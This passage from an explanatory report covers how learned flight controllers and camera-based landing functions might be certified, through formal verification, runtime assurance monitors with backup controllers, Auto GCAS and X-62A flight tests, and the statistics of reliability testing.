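How large a network the tools can verify depends heavily on the size of the region X. The 2026 competition included VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. But questions about image classifiers usually concern tiny changes to one picture, so X is small. The competition can also include benchmarks that no tool can solve, since a tool that runs out of time scores zero on that question. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

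Closed-loop verification is limited to much smaller networks. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. One benchmark is an aircraft collision avoidance system with nine networks, each with five layers of 20 ReLUs. Another is a vehicle controller with a single layer of 500 units. They say that existing methods cannot yet handle the very large networks in many real applications, and that closed-loop behaviour remains a key challenge. A network that can recognise a runway in an image is far larger than these controllers.

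Some tools, such as NNV, a competitor in 2025, have methods that handle large networks and inputs better but provide only probabilistic guarantees. Such a guarantee may be useful evidence, but an applicant should present it alongside test results and not as a proof.

Rounding causes a more practical difficulty, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while computers round at every step. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so the judges could count both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it as correct. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to obey the limits exactly and ran every counterexample in the same software. They acknowledge that results very close to a limit can still depend on the details of the computer.

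An applicant can deal with this by leaving a margin. If the output must stay below 1.5 and the converted network on the aircraft may differ from the trained one by up to 0.01, the applicant should prove that the trained network stays below 1.49. The applicant also needs to show that the difference stays within 0.01 throughout X, not just on the test inputs.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

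Verification requires only the finished weights, so developers can use the same tools on a controller trained by reinforcement learning once they freeze it. The hard part is deciding what to prove, because developers have no table of right answers to check the controller against. The reward can't replace that table, because a controller can earn an excellent average reward and still, on rare occasions, cause a loss of separation.

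The property that matters is that the aircraft stay apart. This is a closed-loop property, the kind the tools are weakest at verifying. Official guidance offers little help. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes formal checking of properties among the relevant evidence for certification, but it excludes reinforcement learning and doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough.

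Verification quickly gets harder as traffic increases. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and handles one intruder. For several intruders, Julian and colleagues score the advisories for each one separately and then combine the scores. In one simulated example, ten aircraft using this method stayed at least 5,564 feet apart. That is encouraging, but a proof for one intruder does not cover the combined method, because a turn away from one aircraft may lead towards another.

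A network that directs ten aircraft and receives two position and two velocity values for each would have 40 inputs. Splitting each input's range in half would produce 2⁴⁰ regions, or about a trillion, and would still be far too coarse to be useful. Bak and Tran's grid would therefore be impractical for this network. Developers could still prove something narrower, for example that the network never issues a turn the aircraft can't fly, and leave separation to an independent monitor.

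### Camera images, where nobody can write the property

For ACAS Xu, engineers can describe X with a few inequalities because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. A camera-based landing function instead receives the brightness of perhaps a million pixels. Its developers would like to prove that the network marks the runway's edges correctly whenever the image contains a runway, but there is no formula for determining which arrays of pixels contain one.

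Even with a better verifier, someone still has to specify the property to be checked. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, but it doesn't remove that need.

The usual substitute is local robustness. Developers take one image and check whether the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. Katz and colleagues ran the equivalent check at five input points on one ACAS Xu network. For three of the points, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input altered the advisory. For the other two, it found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 would. The slowest of these proofs took four hours.

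A robustness check tests whether a network's answer stays the same when the pixels vary, not whether the answer is correct. A network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway may make the same mistake on every variation and pass the check. A correct network can also fail, because its answer has to change somewhere and the image may lie close to that boundary.

Each proof also covers very little of the input space. If the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network are scaled so that each has a range of one, a proof with a δ of 0.1 covers at most a fifth of each range, or 1/3,125 of the whole space (0.2⁵). Several thousand proofs could cover the rest. For an image with a million pixels, the fraction is so small that no practical number of proofs would make a difference. Small changes to individual pixels also don't resemble what happens on an approach. A shadow across the runway or a one-degree tilt of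 the camera can change thousands of pixels by much more than δ.

A robustness proof covers every combination of small pixel errors, which no finite set of tests can do, so it is good evidence about sensor noise and about attackers who can make only tiny changes. Engineers can also model more realistic changes, such as a brighter or darker scene, by adding the same number b to every pixel and letting b vary from −0.2 to 0.2. The verifier then has one variable instead of a million.

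A more ambitious approach is to put a mathematical model of the camera and the scene in front of the network. The inputs become the aircraft's position, its angle and the time of day, and engineers can specify the property they want, that from every position on the approach the network places the centreline within, say, five metres of the true one. The proof would cover only the images that the model produces, so it would not apply to snow, tyre marks or broken lights if the model left them out. Nobody can verify formally that the model includes everything a real camera will see. Its developers would have to compare it with real images, so the claim that the network can find a runway would still depend partly on testing.

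## Limiting a learned controller while it flies

An applicant who can't prove that a learned controller is safe in every situation can still limit what it does in flight. In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor watches the learned controller and gives control to a safe backup when needed. Control engineers first proposed the idea in 1998 as the "simplex architecture". In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its history and repeat an early description of it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

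### When the monitor has to switch

The learned controller sends a command, such as a new pitch angle, several times a second. The monitor checks the aircraft's position and speed and decides whether to allow the command. If so, a switch passes it to the flight controls. If not, the switch passes on commands from the backup, a conventional controller that does something simple, such as levelling the wings and climbing.

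The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum safe distance from its formation leader but is closing too fast for any command to prevent a collision. The monitor therefore has to keep the aircraft within a smaller set of states than the limits allow, so that the backup can always recover.

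Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, define this set mathematically. Let h(x) be the margin to the nearest limit when the aircraft is in state x, and let h_b(x) be the margin within a small set of states that the backup can hold indefinitely, such as steady level flight. If the backup takes over in state x, the aircraft will be in state φ(t, x) after t seconds. The recovery margin is then

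m(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }

If m(x) is zero or more, the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits for T seconds and finish in a state it can hold. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup if the controller's next action could make m(x) negative before the next check.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a certain height and is sinking at 10 metres per second. The backup takes one second to respond, then reduces the sink rate by 5 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 10 metres before the backup responds and another 10 while levelling off, so a monitor that checked continuously would have to switch to the backup 20 metres above the minimum height. If the monitor checks only every half second, the learned controller could raise the sink rate to 12.5 metres per second between checks. The aircraft would lose about 6 metres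 before the next check and another 28 while the backup responds and levels it off, so the monitor has to switch at 34 metres.

Switching fully from the learned controller to a backup can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues planned to test a filter instead, which finds the command closest to the controller's own that meets the safety constraints. Singletary and colleagues mix the controller's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit.

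### What the ASTM standard asks for

The industry standard for this design is ASTM International's F3269. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind but says it may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

The standard treats the learned controller as an "unassured" function, which needs no evidence of conventional development assurance. The monitor, switch and backup do need that evidence, as does an input manager that checks incoming data before the monitor or backup uses it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include FAA and Boeing specialists, explain that these parts need the assurance level the learned function would have needed. For a landing function with no pilot aboard, that is level A.

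The designer also has to work out the system's coverage, which is the set of states in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. The learned controller may not operate outside these states. The designer must also measure every delay between the sensor reading and the completed recovery, and make sure that switching controllers doesn't jolt the aircraft dangerously.

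ASTM intends the standard's design to let developers upgrade the network after certification with little new approval work, because the safety argument depends on the parts that stay the same. Those parts must therefore be able to keep the aircraft safe wherever the network flies it. The network can make the flight smoother or more efficient, but it can't provide a safety-critical function that the backup lacks.

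### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-documented automatic takeover system uses conventional software to protect aircraft when their human pilots fail. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns or become disoriented, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. US Air Force F-16s had 34 such crashes between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to a flight-test official quoted by DefenceTalk. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

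The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the system prompts the pilot to act if a crash is imminent. If the pilot doesn't respond, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can override it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a pilot from an allied nation who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and survived because the system rolled his F-16 upright.

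Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that pulled up too early would interrupt ordinary missions and encourage pilots to turn it off. Auto GCAS therefore has to wait until little time remains, so it must predict the recovery path accurately. ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance but leaves the number to them.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The count is good evidence that automatic takeover can save lives, but it leaves out needless recoveries, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from it.

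ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as its worked example and classes the pilot as the unassured function. In principle, a network could take the pilot's place without any change to the monitor. However, Auto GCAS works because engineers can define the danger precisely and the recovery takes only a few seconds. An airliner's crew has to prevent many accidents in which the danger can't be defined that precisely and the recovery takes longer.

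### The X-62A flights

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight control software. AI agents flew it 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The agents fought simulated opponents, some at long range and others in dogfights.

In September 2023, the learned agents flew against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes that brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. By then the programme had flown 21 times and made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

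That is nearly 5,000 lines of changes per flight, far too many for a conventional airliner programme to approve at that pace. The X-62A team could change the agents that quickly because the protection around them stayed the same. The aircraft's "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, according to The Air Current. The limits are tighter than the F-16's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. With this protection, engineers could switch agents in minutes and fly updated ones within hours.

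The Defense Department acknowledged in a statement that the team was working "in advance of formal verification methods" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). Besides relying on the trips for safety, the team trained and tested the agents to obey flight limits, avoid collisions and follow combat training rules.

Safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, which is encouraging. But the number of times an automatic safeguard tripped would be more informative, because each trip would mean the agent was about to leave its permitted range.

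Until recently, the agents did not have to interpret real sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed this among the X-62A's limitations, along with the lack of uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a press release from Lockheed Martin, which supplied the agent and the sensor.

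Newer forms of runtime assurance have also flown on the X-62A. Singletary and colleagues tested their mixing method in 14 scenarios over five flights, with a human pilot trying to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The system kept the aircraft within all of them. The pilot stood in for a learned controller, so the flights tested only the protection. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The school also tested both a third-party agent and improved safety rules in April 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which gives no results for the rules.

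These flights show that a team can fly agents in a real aircraft without first proving them safe. The X-62A's last backup is a test pilot who is expecting to take over. An airliner without pilots would lack that backup, so the flights don't show that it could safely do the same. The school's chief test pilot rated every test as low risk, by which he meant no riskier than normal F-16 flying. Airline passengers expect a much lower risk than that, and a few dozen flights are too few to demonstrate it.

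### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that tracks only the aircraft's motion may react too late to a mistake by a camera-based landing function. By the time the aircraft has visibly turned towards the wrong runway, it may be too low to recover. Designers therefore also want a monitor that detects images unlike those in the training data.

Such a monitor can measure how far the network's internal values for a new image are from those for its training images. It can also compare several separately trained networks, whose outputs often differ when an image is unlike any in their training data. Another method trains a network to compress and reconstruct normal images, and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. Each method produces a score, and the designer has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more normal ones.

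An example with made-up numbers shows how hard this choice is. Suppose one landing in 10,000 involves unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor catches 95% of those but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal landings. In a million landings, it would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar cases, miss five and raise about 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, and each false alarm might make the aircraft abandon a good approach, which uses fuel, adds work for controllers and carries its own risks.

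Nobody appears to have published miss and false-alarm rates for such a monitor in airline service. Laboratory rates would be hard to apply to airline service because the miss rate depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose. A monitor that flags every image of snow may still miss smoke or a new type of runway light.

The network may also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. A taxiway in low sun or a spoofed satellite position can look normal. ASTM's input manager instead checks whether independent measurements agree. If the satellite position jumps by a mile while the inertial sensors show steady flight, at least one is wrong, even if each looks normal on its own.

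### Correcting known errors with a table

If developers already have the right answer for every input, they don't need to guess which inputs are unfamiliar. In the Safety Nets that Christensen and colleagues built for simplified collision avoidance systems, the aircraft first looks up each input in a table of stored corrections and uses the network's advisory only if the table has no entry for that input.

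Unlike a monitor that estimates danger, this method has no threshold to set and raises no false alarms. Even a poor network can match the original table if the list of corrections is long enough, but a longer list takes more memory. The climbing and descending system shrank by only a little more than a factor of ten, far less than the turning one, because its corrections took up most of the space.

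The method needs a complete table of right answers, so it can't protect a camera-based landing function. It also needs a manageable number of inputs. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), which is slower than most airliners land.

### Where the design breaks down

A small drone can often end its flight safely by landing at once. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which the backup terminates the flight before the aircraft can cross into a populated area. An airliner can't stop in the air, and level flight is safe only while the fuel lasts, so its backup eventually has to choose an airport, fly there and land.

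A conventional automatic landing system could land the aircraft at an airport with suitable radio guidance. If weather closes that airport and the only runway within range has no guidance, this backup cannot land the aircraft. Climbing away from a bad approach is not always possible either, because it requires working engines, enough fuel for another attempt and, after touchdown, enough runway to take off again. Under the ASTM standard, the applicant must either build a backup for these cases or keep the learned controller out of them. But some of these cases start with a failure during flight, so the controller cannot be kept out of them by deciding not to take off.

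Flight tests of autonomous vehicles usually fill such gaps with a safety pilot. Nagarajan and colleagues call this "catch-all recovery function" the prevailing approach. An applicant who removes the pilot must replace that backup with equipment that covers the same states.

The monitor can also fail together with the controller, for example if a spoofed satellite position misleads both. The ASTM standard requires consistency checks on the data, but using different methods and inputs for multiple monitors is optional. The rule against catastrophic single failures may therefore require more independence than the standard does.

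Repeated switching between the learned controller and its backup can be hazardous. Suppose the learned controller keeps descending towards a height limit. The backup climbs, the monitor returns control, and the learned controller descends again. Each cycle may be within the limits, but together they could injure passengers or leave the aircraft low on fuel. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it. They can make the backup keep control until the aircraft is well clear of the limit, or for the rest of the flight. But then a single false alarm could shut out the learned controller when its extra ability would help.

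With several monitors, the backups may conflict, as when a collision avoidance function commands a descent while a terrain function commands a climb. ASTM requires an arbitrator with a priority scheme but doesn't prescribe the priorities, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem. Putting terrain first seems sensible except when the other aircraft is closer than the terrain.

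The hardest problem is that the monitor protects only against dangers that someone has specified. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) presents the design as a way to keep surprises in the learned component from affecting safety. That works only if the limits cover every way a surprise could do harm. A monitor that checks only terrain, speed and runway alignment would let an aircraft land on a runway where a maintenance truck is parked. It would also accept a diversion to an airport that has just closed, because the whole flight there could stay within limits.

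The recovery calculation has the same weakness, because it relies on a model of the aircraft. Ice on the wings or a damaged engine can make the real recovery take longer than the model predicts. The monitor would then switch too late, because its calculation would still show a safe margin. Designers can use a larger margin, but to choose its size they have to decide how much ice and damage to allow for. A larger margin also causes more needless takeovers.

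## Testing: how much evidence would be enough

With a monitor in place, an applicant can claim less reliability for a learned controller, but still has to prove that claim. The obvious method is to run the controller for a long time and count its dangerous failures. The required length of the test follows from basic statistics, and for the most severe failures it is centuries.

### Three divided by the test time

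Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If λ were 3/T, this probability would be e⁻³, or about 5%, and any higher rate would make it lower. A tester who sees no failures in T hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

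Testing must cover 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to show that a catastrophic failure condition meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years to do this. If an independent monitor allows the learned controller to meet a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour instead, the test takes 3 × 10⁶ hours, which the same fleet flies in nine months.

A system that only just met its limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through this test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit. If one failure occurs and the developers leave the fault in place, the bound rises to 4.7/T, so the longer test would have to run for 4.7 billion hours instead of 3 billion.

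Hours in cruise don't count as test evidence for a landing function, just as they don't count in its safety limit. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁶ per landing takes 3 million landings, which would take the same fleet 18 months on two-hour flights.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every hour as equally dangerous, but failures caused by design errors tend to cluster. A network may land aircraft safely for years and then fail on 20 of them in one evening because an airport has changed its lights.

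Test conditions also have to match those in service, because a failure rate applies only to the environment in which it was measured. The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's failure rate in one environment from tests in another (*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). Nine months of flying in Arizona would therefore be poor evidence that a system is safe to fly in Norway.

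The software has to stay the same throughout, since the evidence applies only to the version tested. Finally, somebody has to notice and report every failure. If a crew corrects a bad command without reporting it, the test will undercount failures.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made the same case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. For a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a tester would wait, on average, about 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

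They then considered two ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its developers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini had similar data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

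The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But programmers find the same problems difficult. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testers also cannot establish independence for a very reliable system, because joint failures are as rare as the system failures the test was supposed to measure.

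The same objection applies to a learned controller and its monitor. To show that the monitor misses at most one hazardous output in 1,000, testers need to see it catch 3,000 in a row. If the controller produces one hazardous output per million landings, that would take 3 billion landings, so testers have to create the hazardous outputs themselves. The monitor is then tested only on errors that somebody imagined. The nine-month test therefore depends on the controller and monitor failing independently, and engineers have to argue for that independence from the design.

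### How aviation approves software anyway

Airliners have flown with critical software for decades, and no manufacturer has tested it for 3 billion hours beforehand. The FAA acknowledges in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the circular that defines the severity classes, that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, and it lets applicants use development assurance instead. In a reply to comments from Airbus, EASA said that the probability target for development errors is translated into a level of confidence in the development process. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data. The reason it gives, in a passage reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

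Littlewood and Strigini considered it inconsistent that the industry demands a very low failure probability, finds that nobody can demonstrate it, and then accepts weaker evidence. Defenders of the practice can point to its results. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. The 737 MAX crashes came later. Whether they break that record depends on whether flawed requirements count as software errors, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. Rushby had already traced the software incidents he knew of to flawed requirements.

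It is still odd that careful development should produce a particular failure rate. DO-178B, the predecessor of the present standard, had 65 objectives at level B and 66 at level A, although the tolerated failure rate drops by a factor of 100 between them. Rushby's explanation, which builds on work by Littlewood and Strigini, is that checking makes it more likely that the software has no dangerous faults at all. He calls such software perfect, and

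P(failure) ≤ P(failure, if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Testing reduces the first factor, and careful development reduces the second. Rushby offers two readings of the service record and does not know which is right. In one, the software standard by itself achieves a probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. In the other, the real failure rate is nearer 10⁻⁷. The standard then contributes perhaps 10⁻⁴, and the remaining factor of 10⁻³ comes from the huge amount of whole-aircraft testing that manufacturers do but claim no credit for.

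Neither reading helps with most learned components. A runway detector that misses some runways in its own test data is certainly imperfect, so P(imperfect) is 1 and testing alone has to establish the probability of failure. Aviation's usual argument can still apply to the conventional code that runs the network, and perhaps to a small network that developers have proved safe for every input, provided the proof covers the right property. It does not carry over to a large network that processes camera images.

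It carries over better to the monitor. Rushby and Littlewood showed that, for two channels where either can prevent the accident, it is legitimate to multiply the failure probability of one by the probability that the other is imperfect. A controller that fails once in a million landings, with a monitor that has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, would then meet 10⁻⁹ without a test of independence. (Broken hardware and shared sensors need their own analysis.) But 99.9% is a lot to believe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed n times out of n. The chance that it succeeds next time is

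(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes give 92%. It takes 998 to reach 99.9%, and they must all come from similar projects.

### Simulating encounters

Simulation can supply far more test cases than flying. It works best when engineers can split a rare event into a situation that seldom arises and a failure that is fairly common in that situation. For example, designers of collision avoidance systems simulate only encounters, in which two aircraft are already on converging paths, and use recorded traffic to estimate how often encounters happen.

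When Julian and colleagues simulated a network for ACAS Xu, 1.27 encounters in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision. Over 1.5 million encounters, that is about 190 near collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 7%. If an aircraft had such an encounter once in 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure), it would have 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ near mid-air collisions per flight hour. This calculation doesn't require simulating a billion flight hours, but if the encounter rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the result will be too, and running more simulations would not reveal the error.

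Butler and Finelli foresaw this use of fast testing. They calculated that a system receiving one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input, compared with 1.1 million years for a system receiving ten inputs a second. They thought this would not help with flight controls, which need at least ten inputs a second. Computing has since become much cheaper. If a simulated landing lasts three minutes, 10,000 computers working in real time could finish 3 billion landings in under two years.

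Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that such testing has become feasible. They now doubt the simulator and the "oracle", the program that decides whether each result was correct. Three billion simulated landings produce too many results for people to check. An oracle that misses one bad landing in 1,000 at random does little harm, but one that uses the same faulty runway map as the landing function may pass every landing that the map spoils. A clean result is then no evidence about that kind of failure. They also reject the common reading of their 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of about 10⁻⁴ on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

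### Searching for failures on purpose

Random simulation mostly tests cases that the system handles easily. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for ACAS X, uses a second program to control everything the system doesn't, such as wind, sensor noise and the other aircraft's turns. The program receives a reward for causing a near collision and a penalty for each unlikely event it uses. Over many attempts, it learns to find the most probable ways for the system to fail.

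Suppose the other aircraft has a 10% chance of turning unexpectedly in each second of a 30-second encounter. A near collision that requires turns in exactly three particular seconds has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9²⁷, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so random simulation would produce it about once in 17,000 runs. One that requires turns in exactly six particular seconds has a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁸, or about once in 12 million runs. The search favours the three-turn case because its penalty is smaller, so developers learn about the more likely danger sooner.

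Bak and Tran's backward search also found ACAS Xu failures that random simulation had missed. Unlike adaptive stress testing, their method covers every state in its model. If a stress test finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. The number of failures a stress test finds is not a failure rate, because the search is designed to produce failures.

### Making rare conditions common

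Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous cases, but it corrects for doing so and therefore gives a rate. The tester makes rare conditions more frequent in the simulator and gives each failure a smaller weight in return:

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(x)/q(x), over the runs x that fail

Here N is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of the conditions x in real life, and q(x) is their probability in the simulator.

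In an invented example, a landing function meets severe wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground, on one landing in 10,000. It fails on one in 1,000 of those landings, so its overall failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per landing. Ordinary simulation would need a billion landings to produce 100 failures. If every simulated landing has severe wind shear, 100,000 landings are enough. Each failure is then weighted by 1/10,000, the frequency of severe wind shear, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁷ per landing.

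The method assumes that the tester knows which conditions lead to failures and how often those conditions occur. Suppose the function also fails on one calm landing in a million, for some unrelated reason. The true failure rate is then 11 times the estimate, and the test would miss this because it includes no calm landings. Adding 100,000 calm landings would probably not help, since the chance of a failure in them is only about 10%. A directed search beforehand can suggest which conditions to include.

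### Starting from a belief

An applicant also has evidence from before the test, such as development records and experience with similar systems. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses this evidence to form a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates that belief with the test results by a fixed rule.

With no prior opinion, the test adds little. Littlewood and Strigini showed that after t₀ failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another t hours is

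t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand without one. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability gives a higher estimate, but most of that estimate then comes from the prior, not the test. In their example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only 1,000, must believe before the test begins that the system already has an even chance of nearly a million.

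A conservative prior limits how much an optimistic expert's opinion can add to the case for safety. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert's claim, which will rarely be certain. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a function fails on at most one landing in 100,000. The cautious assumption is that if the expert is wrong, the function fails on every landing. The overall chance of failure on a given landing is then about 1%, almost all of it from the expert's doubt.

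Testing can reduce that doubt, since a function that always failed would not survive its first landing. Let θ be the probability, before the test, that the system is perfect in Rushby's sense, and assume the worst about the rest. After T clean hours, the expected failure rate is then at most

(1 − θ) / (2.718 × θ × T)

With θ at 90%, reaching an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 41 million hours, or ten years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. With θ at 99%, it takes 11 months. An expected rate is a weaker claim than a 95% bound, so the comparison with 750 years makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The gain comes entirely from believing that the system may be perfect. One dangerous failure during the test sets θ to zero, and θ is already zero for a learned component with known errors.

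Researchers have looked for other kinds of prior evidence for learned components. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines evidence of a network's robustness with its operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in service. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) calculates a level of confidence in the properties of a complete system. It applies this method to an autonomous aviation system, partly to guide decisions during operation. Both approaches make the reasoning explicit, so a reviewer can challenge each number, but the conditions that matter most still have the least data.

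### Running silently beside a crew

A silent trial doesn't need a simulator. The airline installs the learned function on ordinary flights, where it receives live data and records what it would have done while the crew flies the aircraft. Its errors can't hurt anyone as long as the installation doesn't disturb other equipment. Control centres can test software for controllers the same way.

With two-hour flights, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft makes 2 million landings a year. If the function made no dangerous errors on any of them, in real weather with real sensors, the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous errors would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. But someone has to decide what counts as an error. If the function disagreed with the crew on 1% of landings, there would be 20,000 disagreements a year to review, and the crew would sometimes be wrong.

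The trial also relies on the function getting the same camera images as it would if it were flying. The crew keeps the aircraft near the centreline, so the camera nearly always looks down the runway from there. If a function with a slight bias to the left were flying, the aircraft would drift, and the function would get images from an unfamiliar angle and perhaps make a larger error. The silent trial would record only the slight bias, because the crew prevents the drift. Developers can use the recordings to start simulations in which the function has control, but the results then depend on the simulator again.

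### Events that nobody simulated

Each of these methods has trouble with events that are rare and unforeseen. A simulator contains only the weather, traffic and faults that its makers put in. Suppose one landing in 10 million involves something they left out, such as a new kind of construction light beside the runway, and the function always fails when it occurs. The real failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per landing. Three billion simulated landings without a failure would indicate a rate below 10⁻⁹, which is at least 100 times too low.

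A silent trial could eventually encounter the light, but at 2 million landings a year, the chance of that happening in the first year is only about 18%. Some functions exist only for such events. *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) discusses onboard systems that prevent loss of control, which must work in rare and unanticipated circumstances and do no harm the rest of the time. Millions of uneventful flight hours are good evidence that such a system doesn't interfere, but they don't test whether it would save the aircraft.

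When a trial reveals a new problem, fixing it weakens the evidence already collected. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, so developers need another long run to regain confidence. Retraining a network is a particularly broad fix because it affects more than the original problem. If the developers retrained every month, the fleet would fly only about 333,000 hours with each version, and the bound would never get below 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

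Developers can recover part of the evidence by replaying the recorded flights through the new version. This works for single decisions, such as locating the runway in an image, but not for flights on which the new version would have steered differently. They also have to leave out any recordings they used for retraining. Those include the flights that revealed the problem, so the new version has to be tested on new examples of the situation it was retrained to handle.

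The table applies the rule of three to a version that doesn't change, with the same fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet | Feasible source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Under 7 hours | A flight test programme |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 27 days | A silent trial on part of an airline fleet |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 9 months | A silent trial on a large fleet, with simulation for the cases where the system has control |
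| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 7.5 years | Simulation checked against real traffic before approval; the service record only afterwards |
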